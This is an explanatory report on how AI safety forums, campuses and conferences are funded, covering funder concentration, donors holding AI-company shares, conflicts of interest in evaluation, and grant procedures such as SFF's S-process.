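# Who funds the venues where AI safety ideas are debated, and how funding shapes them

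## What AI safety venues do and the ways to pay for them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The people who do it work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small nonprofits. They disagree about basic matters, such as how soon dangerous systems will arrive and which research would help. A research agenda is a line of research with its own questions and methods. Two examples are interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, and agent foundations, an attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and act on them.

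Researchers need somewhere to present such agendas to people who will criticize them. A venue is a forum, conference, campus, shared office, journal or preprint server (a site for papers not yet peer reviewed) where researchers present and debate ideas. Older sciences do much of this in journals and at scientific society meetings, while AI safety has relied on newer and less formal venues.

The best-known online forum is LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Anyone can read it or submit a post, though moderators reject many submissions. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs it, added the AI Alignment Forum for technical work in 2018. In a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that the vast majority of public thinking about existential risk from AI had taken place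 on these two sites, especially before 2022. Habryka had an incentive to make this claim because he was seeking funding, but the testimonials he collected suggest that researchers do find the sites useful. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, credited a LessWrong series called *Embedded Agency* with giving him some understanding of what agent foundations was about.

Conferences bring the same people together in person for a few days. The Sanity & Survival Summit, a retreat that Habryka's team ran in 2021, centred on written memos instead of talks, and organisers of later meetings in the field copied the format.

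Shared offices and campuses host debate all year round. Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021, and about 500 to 600 people, including guests, used it before it closed. Rent was $70,000 a month and food and drink about $35,000, according to staff figures in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. With contractors and staff time, the total comes to roughly $1.4 million a year. Lightcone then moved its effort to Lighthaven, a campus of several buildings around a courtyard. In the old office, established researchers had found the stream of newcomers overwhelming, and the newcomers had idealised them. At Lighthaven, a training programme can have its own building while everyone still meets outside.

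### The free-reader problem

An extra reader costs a forum nothing, unlike an extra person in a shared office, who needs a desk and lunch. Most of the difficulty of paying for forums starts from this difference. Neylon (2017), in *Sustaining Scholarly Infrastructures through Collective Action*, treats research databases and archives as close to public goods, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep anybody out. Readers benefit whether or not they pay, so a purely self-interested reader never pays. Neylon takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

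Lightcone's budget on Manifund, from about 2024, allotted $1.4 million a year to LessWrong and related online work, with $1.3 million for staff and $0.1 million for hosting and software. Cheaper servers would therefore save little. The forum had around 3 million visitors a year, so the cost was less than 50 cents per visitor, but the site's survival doesn't depend on any one visitor paying that amount.

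Much of the benefit also goes to people who never visit. Suppose a student reads an argument on the forum, changes career because of it, and five years later finds a flaw in a company's safety tests. The company, its customers and perhaps many strangers benefit, but nobody could work out how much to charge each of them.

An operator can turn a public good into what economists call a club good by requiring a login and charging for entry, as subscription journals do. Digital clubs can grow very large because members do not crowd each other, but as they grow, more members share what they have paid for with outsiders, and the operator spends more on keeping outsiders out. A paywall would do more serious harm to an AI safety forum. Lightcone started the Alignment Forum so that newcomers could learn the field's ideas without personally knowing one of a handful of researchers, and charging for entry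 would defeat that purpose.

LessWrong more or less tried doing without payment. Yudkowsky and his colleagues stopped maintaining the site around 2012, and by 2016 it was, in Habryka's account, basically dead, with about a quarter of its peak activity. Habryka, who then rebuilt it, blames outdated software and the lack of dedicated moderators. Neylon finds a similar weakness in medium-sized scholarly infrastructure. Small groups can agree to maintain a shared resource, and a few governments can agree to fund a very large one, but the resources in between often depend on one grant after another.

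Under Olson's theory, a large group can pay for a shared good in three ways. It can compel contributions, as a government does through taxes or a university does when it takes a share of every research grant for its library. It can sell contributors something private and produce the shared good as a by-product. Or it can reduce the number of parties who must agree, so that a few large ones pay and the rest benefit for free.

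Sometimes a single player gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. Nielsen, a physicist who has written about how scientists organise their work, explains Olson's reasoning with a company that can raise prices for its whole industry by cutting its own production. Suppose a cut that lowers the industry's output by 1 percent raises the price by 4 percent. A company with a share *s* of the market loses 1/*s* percent of its own sales and earns about 4 percent more on the rest. It gains if 1/*s* is below 4, meaning it holds more than about a quarter of the market. Its smaller rivals also get the higher price, without cutting production.

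The same reasoning applies to a foundation. If it spends a hypothetical $100 million a year on AI safety, a forum that costs $1.4 million is worth funding if it makes the rest of that work at least 1.4 percent more valuable. An ordinary reader could never justify the expense this way. This is why free venues often end up with a patron, a funder whose contribution is too large for the venue to replace easily.

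Donors can also free-ride on one another. Investors want to be early because early money buys more of a company, but in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last", according to the website of Lightcone Commons, a platform that Lightcone launched in 2026 to help donors share costs. A donor who waits may find that others have already paid, and can keep the money for a cause that nobody else would support.

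### What advertising would bring in

Newspapers and social networks met the free-reader problem by selling their readers' attention. Lightcone has worked out what LessWrong could earn that way. The forum had around 20 million page views a year, and Google's AdSense programme, which places advertisements on other people's websites, pays about $2 per thousand views for a mostly American and English-speaking audience:

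20,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $2 = $40,000 a year.

LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year, so advertising would cover at most 4 percent of that. To raise even $1 million a year, it would need 500 million annual views, or advertisers willing to pay $50 per thousand views.

YouTube's advertising rates lead to a similar estimate. Readers spent about 12 million minutes a year on the site. Showing them one advertisement every six minutes, or 2 million a year, would earn $30,000 at $15 per thousand. Sponsorship deals like those video makers sign might double or triple that.

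An organisation that wanted to buy 20 million visits from people like LessWrong's readers would pay $40 million at a typical $2 per click, a thousand times what the forum could earn by showing them advertisements. The gap exists because most people who see an advertisement do not click on it. This is weak evidence that the forum is worth $40 million, since nobody has offered to buy the visits. But it shows that the income a venue can earn from attention is a poor measure of what that attention may be worth to somebody with a message.

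### Six possible payers

So most of the money has to come from elsewhere. There are six candidates, and many venues live on a mixture.

A patron pays to keep a venue it values running. If it gives general support, a grant the recipient may spend as it sees fit, it formally gets little else in return. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) describes two such grants, worth $2.96 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest grantmaker in AI safety. It gave $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. The exit grant shows the risk of relying on a patron, which can end a whole line of a venue's budget with one decision. Writers and staff who know this may also stop saying things the patron would dislike,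 even if nobody has asked them to.

A patron's own finances also matter. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two major funders of the field, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI companies' valuations would cut the field's income just as the companies got into trouble. A commenter on Chen's draft was less worried, arguing that money for AI safety would be worth much less in that case.

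An institution is safer with several funders than with one. United States agencies paid for the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of the structures of biological molecules, for decades after 1971. Its funding became uncertain in the early 2000s, and in 2003 it joined a consortium in which American, European and Japanese data centres each raise money from their own region's funders. Neylon points out that the archive now has some protection if one region's funding fails.

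Members pay for things that only members get. Publishers join Crossref to assign its permanent identifiers to their articles, and as a by-product everyone gets a largely open catalogue of the literature. In *Squaring Circles*, an earlier version of the same argument, Neylon suggests that a venue might also sell training, entry to valued meetings or a say in its priorities. Selling a say in priorities is risky because people who cannot pay dues lose theirs. Lightcone's gifts to donors slightly resemble membership benefits. Donors get a T-shirt above $1,000 and can have a plaque on campus above $2,000. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million at one count, though presumably few people donated to get the T-shirt.

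Users can pay for the service itself, by buying a ticket, renting a room or subscribing to a database. Nonprofits call this income program revenue, and Lighthaven earns it by renting space to other organisations for events. The Arabidopsis Information Resource, a database of plant genetics, was free until the US National Science Foundation withdrew its grant. Its managers then let each internet address view a number of pages free every month (75 when Neylon wrote) and charged heavy users, companies more than academics. They reported no substantial fall in use. They also said that charging gave them "a business incentive to increase usage", and Neylon concludes that they attended more to subscribers than to the parts of the database that served the wider public. A campus that depends on rent is under similar pressure to favour whoever can afford the rooms.

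A host institution gives a venue legal status, accounting and sometimes salaries. In return, it gets a service its own people use and some credit for supporting it. Lightcone began inside the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and the preprint server arXiv long depended on a host university. The venue risks its independence, because a board with other priorities oversees its staff and money. Neylon thinks the governance of most long-lived scholarly infrastructure, including arXiv, is a historical accident that people revisit only in a crisis.

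Many journals that are free to read charge authors a fee to publish, called an article processing charge. The fee buys authors a wider audience, but the journal risks losing good authors who can't afford it and gaining a reason to accept weak papers from those who can. AI safety forums charge nothing to post. The closest equivalent to an author fee is at Inkhaven, a residency at Lighthaven in November 2025 where 41 writers each published a blog post every day. It brought in $2,000 to $4,000 per resident, and about half of the residents needed financial help.

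Corporate sponsors pay to have their names on the programme and to spend time with people they might hire. Inkhaven raised about $75,000 from sponsors. Sponsorship is more worrying in AI safety than in most fields because some of the richest potential sponsors are the AI companies, whose conduct is a large part of what the field argues about. Even if a sponsor demands nothing, organisers who want its money again next year might avoid inviting speakers it would dislike.

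### Who pays, who decides and whose ideas gain

Knowing where the money comes from does not settle who runs a venue, and neither fact settles which research agendas do well there.

Sometimes the organisation that provides the money also controls the venue. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme offers researchers grants, computing power and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and Foresight chooses who gets them. It gives priority to projects whose members want to be there in person. General support separates these roles. For example, Open Philanthropy paid for LessWrong, and Lightcone decided how to run it.

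Lightcone Commons lets donors choose where their money goes, either directly or by following evaluators who rank the applicants, and no donor can block another's grant (Habryka, 2026). Habryka also has influence over the process. He personally selects any evaluators the donors don't bring themselves, can remove a donor if negotiations make no progress, and may refuse to pass a grant through Lightcone's own nonprofit. Lightcone, which relies largely on donations, also takes a 3 percent fee, so it now earns money from donations meant for others.

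It is much harder to establish whose ideas gain. Inkhaven's residents wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong in November 2025, and their posts averaged 50 points in readers' votes, compared with 27.8 for the others. The money that writers and sponsors put into this campus residency therefore changed what people read on the forum, though nobody paid for any particular opinion. A patron's influence is also hard to separate from its choice of whom to fund. If a foundation supports a forum where most writers favour interpretability, the grant may have drawn them to the subject, or the foundation may have picked the forum because they already favoured it. To tell which, one has to compare the forum with a similar one that got no grant, or watch what its writers do when the money stops.

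## The funders and how concentrated their money is

Technology fortunes pay for most philanthropic work on AI safety. In 2025 the field's main grantmakers gave about $550 million, including roughly $400 million from Coefficient Giving. Their forecasts for 2026 add up to nearly $1.8 billion. Funders don't all report their giving the same way, so the table gives public estimates from summer 2026, which are based on grant databases, announcements and, in one case, a job advertisement.

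| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Facebook) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Mainly Jaan Tallinn (Skype) | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies | 30 | 100 |
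| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 10 | no forecast |
| Manifund | Donors who use its website | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donations | 3 | no forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Other funders, including Coefficient Giving | 0 | 4 |
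| Total | | 554 | 1,780 |

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, alongside global health and farm animal welfare. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. This outside money had more than doubled in a year. About 70 of its staff work on AI safety grants, compared with 13 at Longview and eight or fewer at each of the others.

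The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018. It mostly advises rich people, designing giving strategies and recommending grants, though it also runs some funds of its own. Its 2026 figure is extrapolated from the total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year. If one donor made a very large gift in the spring, the estimate is much too high.

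SFF gave about $34 million to 89 organisations in its 2025 round, roughly $29 million of it for AI. The rest went to biosecurity and various other causes, so the table overstates SFF's AI giving by about $6 million. Tallinn's priorities are unusually specific and include speed limits and off-switches for AI, certification of data centres, and committees that can veto dangerous projects.

Other funders have different priorities. Macroscopic focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. Schmidt Sciences prefers academic research, and its wider AI portfolio includes work that speeds up AI capabilities. Its 2025 entry is one $10 million programme of 27 grants. At the small end, the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and Manifund lets chosen people give away money on their own judgment. An unknown researcher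 may have a better chance with these two than with Coefficient Giving, which finds most of its grantees itself.

Governments do not appear in the table. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supports outside researchers through its Alignment Project. The project began in 2025 with about £15 million from public, corporate and charitable partners. Project grants like these reach a forum or campus only if the researcher spends some of the money there.

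### Why the totals differ

Coefficient Giving has two correct figures for its 2024 spending on AI safety, because they cover different grants. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building, which means training people and supporting the organisations they work in. The CEO's letter gives $46 million, which covers only the technical safety team's grants. In 2025 the broad total doubled to $351 million, while the narrow one more than tripled to $157 million. The broad count is more useful for a study of venues, since a grant to a forum or a shared office is more likely to count as field-building than as technical research.

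Neither figure matches the table's $400 million, which is the sum of the public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. That sum is larger than the organisation's own figure even though it excludes private grants, whose total is unknown. The most likely explanation is that the two funds also pay for work on AI policy and on some risks unrelated to AI.

Coefficient Giving reports the money it commits each year, and some of those commitments cover several years. In 2026 its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. Its grantees will therefore spend less in 2026 than the $1 billion it expects to commit that year.

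Forecasts are even less reliable, including funders' forecasts of their own giving. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. That grant is larger than the $154 million that all the other funders in the table together gave in 2025.

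### The concentration index

Economists measure how far a market depends on its biggest participants with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index. If the funders supply shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ of the total, the index is

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

*H* equals 1 when one funder supplies all the money, and 1/*n* when *n* funders give the same amount. So 1/*H* is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. Because *H* is the sum of the funders' squared shares, large shares count much more than small ones.

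In 2025 Coefficient Giving's share was 400/554, or 72 percent, and its square is 0.521. Longview's 11 percent contributes 0.012, SFF's 6 percent 0.004 and Macroscopic's 5 percent 0.003. The four smallest funders contribute about 0.001 between them:

*H* = 0.521 + 0.012 + 0.004 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.541.

The inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 1.8, so the field was as concentrated as if it had 1.8 equal funders. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18, and the field's index is about three times that. The comparison is loose, because the guidelines concern companies that might raise prices, while a dominant funder is more like a dominant buyer.

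Under the 2026 forecasts, the index falls to about 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal funders. Coefficient Giving more than doubles its giving, but its share drops from 72 to 56 percent because the other funders' combined giving grows fivefold. Nearly all of that growth comes from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, and the forecasts for these two are among the least certain in the table. If Longview's donors gave nothing after June, and the OpenAI Foundation stopped at the $130 million in grants it had announced by the summer, the index would be 0.48, or 2.1 equal funders. The field has probably become less concentrated, but how much less depends on a few gifts.

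The choice of source matters less for 2025. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead of $400 million gives an index of 0.51. A more serious problem is that the table lists grantmakers, and one donor can fund several of them. Tallinn finances SFF, Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, and both contribute to Lightcone Commons. The table also counts money twice when one grantmaker funds another, as Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot. These amounts are small, though, and removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot only raises the 2026 index from 0.38 to 0.39.

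Coefficient Giving's outside donors have a larger effect in the opposite direction. They supplied about a fifth of its money across all causes. If the same fraction held for AI safety, and many small donors made up that fifth, Good Ventures' share of the 2025 total would be 58 percent and the index about 0.35. Outsiders can't check this because Coefficient Giving does not publish the split by cause. Those donors have also left much of the choice of grants to Coefficient Giving's staff. The 0.35 figure is therefore better for judging a venue's exposure to one donor changing its mind, while 0.54 is better for judging how far one group of people decides who gets funded.

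These figures describe the whole field, and a single venue may look quite different. If one patron pays 80 percent of a forum's budget and thousands of readers give the rest, the forum's index is about 0.64, even if that patron is a minor funder by the field's standards. The index would stay the same if ten new billionaires began funding safety research elsewhere. A campus that rents its rooms to fifty organisations in equal amounts has an index of 0.02. But if one foundation pays for most of those organisations, the campus depends on that foundation much more than an index of direct payers would show.

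### Money from AI company shares

The next large donors are likely to be people and institutions that own parts of AI companies. The Axios journalist Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, holds 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint its board. The foundation planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The $250 million in the table is a guess at how much of that would go to what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs that programme.

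Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could add far more money. Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded it, and many of its staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. Charities stand to benefit through three arrangements, some much more binding than others.

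Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of its stock, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, those shares were worth about $74 billion. The board may add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in its value above a baseline. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic owns the fund outright and has set no timetable for giving the money away.

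AI safety venues should not expect much money from the fund Anthropic describes in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company says it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. It mentions using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to specific groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts.

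Employees are a more promising source. About half take part in a programme under which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Anthropic makes the match in non-voting Class N stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so a charity that receives it gains an interest in the company's success without a say in how the company behaves.

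The seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that promise at $112 billion, based on the offer price. But Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have yet to decide on amounts, dates or recipients.

Little of this money is available yet. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering, or until mid-May 2027, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Employees can then put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends gifts later. The law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts, so some of the money may take years to reach a working charity.

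Its value will also change in the meantime. The fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Four days later the share price had fallen, and they were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion drop is more than six times what the funders in the table expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

If employees and the match directed just 1 percent of their $76 billion to AI safety each year, or $760 million, in gifts too small to affect the concentration index individually, the index on the 2026 forecasts would fall from 0.38 to 0.19, equivalent to having more than five equal funders. But all the new donors would hold shares in the same company, so a fall in its share price would reduce all their giving at once.

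Coefficient Giving cites a possible wave of new philanthropy as a reason to expand its grants now, since organisations need time to hire before they can use larger sums well. Berger said at a public discussion in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. If he is right, venues would depend less on one funder, which is the usual argument for having several large ones. Many venues would also have donors with a stake in the topics debated there.

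### When donors own part of the company under discussion

Suppose a forum publishes a careful argument that Anthropic's safety tests are inadequate, and most of the forum's donors own Anthropic shares. The forum's operator is more likely to worry about offending the donors than about reducing the value of their shares, because one article will rarely move the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Donors who work at Anthropic, or whose friends do, may think the article unfair and give to something else next year. The operator can avoid offending them without rejecting the article, for example by featuring another one more prominently.

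The problem predates the share sale. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic, both invested in Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021, and Moskovitz was also one of its earliest investors. These early investors were behind most of the field's philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving, SFF and Macroscopic together gave 84 percent of the 2025 money in the table. Much of that money was made from Facebook and Skype, however, and the investors' stakes in Anthropic may have changed since 2021.

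A spokesman for Tuna and Moskovitz told The New York Times that they had moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit early in 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's report at length. Moskovitz, who had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

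That statement is decent evidence that holding a stake doesn't silence an investor. It is weaker evidence about the people he funds, who may not know how much criticism he would welcome. The spokesman would not name the nonprofit that received the shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether it funds AI safety work or who decides what it does with the shares. If it does fund such work, the couple no longer gain personally, but the grantees' budgets still rise and fall with the value of Anthropic's shares.

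Bak-Coleman has made the sharpest public version of the charge, against the organisations that test AI companies' models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to use independent evaluators, share funders and former staff with the industry they judge. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), objects that the group's written standard for independence allows donors to hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. As an example of what the standard would permit, Bak-Coleman imagines a father who invests in his children's AI company while his charity pays for the organisation that evaluates it.

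Shared money and staff create an opportunity for bias, but they don't show that any particular evaluation was wrong. The objection about disclosure still holds even if every evaluator is honest, because readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about. The same applies to forums and conferences. Those that disclose anything about their funding usually name their donors but not what those donors own.

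Some investors reply that venture capital firms would have financed the AI companies anyway, so a donor who invests and gives the profits to safety work has added money to safety while doing little harm. Tallinn has described his own policy in roughly those terms. Even if this argument is right about harm, the conflict of interest remains. One critic told Tallinn that an investment also looks like an endorsement, which makes it harder for the investor to speak against the company later.

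An Anthropic employee who holds equity and has pledged half of it to charity doubted that the shares affected their decisions much, and thought the good the money could do was worth the risk. This may well be true of that employee. On the Effective Altruism Forum, critics answer that individual integrity is beside the point. They compare AI safety with a research institute that depends on a drug company's money. Its researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but if one turns out not to, the institute will find it harder to say so.

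Another reply is that there are many new donors. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so if half of them give, a venue could lose a few who dislike an article and keep the rest, which is an advantage over having a single patron. This works best if the donors decide independently, which colleagues who read the same forums may not do.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that people who test the company's models should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. The company acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A venue that kept donated Anthropic shares as an endowment would not meet Anthropic's standard for evaluators. It could meet the equity requirement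 by selling the shares on the day it received them, but it would still depend on the next gift.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has a stricter policy. Its *Why donate?* rules out donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder had described a looser policy of accepting such gifts if they stayed below half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. The stricter rule costs METR money just as these employees become rich. METR still depends somewhat on AI companies, which it says give it access to their models and free use of them.

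For a discussion forum, a complete ban on donations from company employees might do more harm than good. Many people argue on a forum, so a biased operator has to work harder to tilt the result than a biased evaluator who delivers a verdict. Capping company employees' share of the budget and publishing a list of what large donors own would deal with much of the problem with less harm. Whether the bias exists is partly testable. Some members of the effective altruism community fear that writers with ties to Anthropic will go easy on it and be harder on OpenAI. If so, the same lapse should draw milder criticism when Anthropic commits it, and the difference should be greatest in venues that rely most on money from Anthropic's shareholders.

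## How funders decide which venues and projects to pay for

AI safety funders choose which venues to pay for in four main ways.

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who judges | Who can block a grant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme officer (Coefficient Giving) | Mostly the funder's own staff | One grantmaker and one colleague | The colleague or Good Ventures | 12 days in a fast case |
| S-process (SFF) | Applicants | A panel of evaluators | The funder, who adjusts the final amounts | Six to eight months per round |
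| Regranting and fast grants (Manifund, BlueDot) | Applicants or the grantmaker | Usually one person | The organisation that sends the money | Days to weeks |
| Public fundraising | The venue | Each donor | Nobody | Often months |

The size of a typical grant varies just as much. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants averaging about $1.8 million, SFF made 89 averaging just under $390,000, and Manifund made 234 averaging about $26,000. Staff time explains some of the gap. Under Coefficient Giving's 2026 forecast, its AI safety staff each have to commit roughly $14 million on average. An officer who spends a week on a $30,000 workshop has used about 2% of the year to commit about 0.2% of that sum.

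### Programme officers

A programme officer manages a funder's grants in one subject. At Coefficient Giving, the officer usually finds the recipient, and sometimes encourages a suitable person to start a new organisation. After investigating, the officer needs active approval from only one other person for a typical grant. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. The money will help set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

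Coefficient Giving also publishes calls for proposals. Its 2025 call for technical safety research listed 21 research areas. Researchers can use the list to see which agendas have funding. A forum for debating all 21 doesn't fit within any one area, so its organizers have to seek funding under another category.

After the officer approves a grant, Good Ventures must still agree to pay for it. Formally, Open Philanthropy only "recommended" the money it directed to Lightcone in 2023. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, an outsider's assessment, says Moskovitz had ruled out whole areas, including policy groups willing to work with the political right and community building among rationalists, the people around LessWrong who try to improve their own reasoning. The reviewer accepts that donors may refuse to fund what they don't want to defend, but wants a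 public list of the grants that staff would have liked to make, so that other funders can pay for them.

Such a veto can take effect before anyone has judged the organisations it affects. Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, commented on a Lightcone fundraising appeal that Good Ventures had left the area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to continue the grants. Rose still thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for the field. Another funder who knew only that the grants had stopped could easily have taken this as a negative judgement of LessWrong.

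Programme officers can follow a grantee for years, talk in confidence and suggest a bigger plan, which suits established teams that can absorb millions of dollars. This approach works less well for people the officers have never heard of. An officer's mistake about a research agenda is also hard to correct, because no other funder has a budget of similar size.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides the decision among a panel of evaluators, using a method called the S-process. The S stands for simulation, because the funder and the evaluators can try out different choices and see how the grants would change.

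The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally considers an application only if it has a Speculation Grant, a small early grant from a "speculator" whom Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser trusts to make quick decisions. SFF says over 95 percent of past applications had one, though an evaluator can occasionally admit an application without one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the next steps. Each evaluator draws a curve for each organisation, showing how much good another dollar would do once the organisation has received a given amount. The evaluators discuss and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing the value of letting each one direct another dollar. The software then takes turns on the evaluators' behalf. At each turn it allocates a small sum, $1,000 in the 2021 round, to whichever organisation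 that evaluator values most at that point. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 and trusts two evaluators, Alice and Bob, with $50,000 each. A forum and a research lab have applied. Alice rates the forum's first dollar at 10 points and the lab's at 6. Bob rates the forum's at 4 and the lab's at 8. Every rating falls by one point for each $10,000 the organisation receives, whoever gives it. For example, once the forum has received *F* thousand dollars, Alice rates its next dollar at 10 − *F*/10.

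Alice's first $1,000 goes to the forum and Bob's goes to the lab. Neither switches, because the two organisations receive money at the same pace and the ratings fall together. Each organisation ends up with $50,000. If the funder had trusted only Alice, the forum would have received the first $40,000. She would then have rated the next dollar to either organisation at 6 points and split the remaining $60,000 equally.

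Now suppose Alice is a friend of the person who runs the forum and has to recuse herself, so she can fund only the lab. Bob also prefers the lab at first, and they each give it $20,000. Bob now rates the lab's next dollar at 4, the same as the forum's first dollar, so he starts funding the forum while Alice continues to fund the lab. She stops when the lab has $60,000, because she rates its next dollar at zero. Bob splits his last $10,000 between the lab and the forum, and Alice's last $10,000 goes back to the funder.

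| Who directs the money | Forum | Lab | Back to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Bob alone | $30,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Both equally | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Both, with Alice recused from the forum | $25,000 | $65,000 | $10,000 |
| Both, with Bob recused from the forum | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

Alice's recusal halves the forum's grant, even though nobody thinks any less of the forum. Bob's recusal would not reduce the grant, because he wasn't going to give the forum any money. Most real recusals probably reduce grants, as Alice's does, because people tend to think well of their friends' projects.

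SFF's evaluators declare their conflicts of interest near the start of a round, and in 2021 the panel voted on them. A recused evaluator could answer questions about the organisation but not fund it. Lightcone wrote in its 2026 fundraising appeal that about half of SFF's evaluators had historically had to recuse themselves from recommending money for it, because its staff are friends with many of the people SFF recruits. Although Lightcone was seeking donations, the claim is believable in such a small field. Even so, Lightcone's $1,311,000 in 2025 was the fifth-largest recommendation on SFF's published list. Tallinn is holding back half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone to recover an earlier advance.

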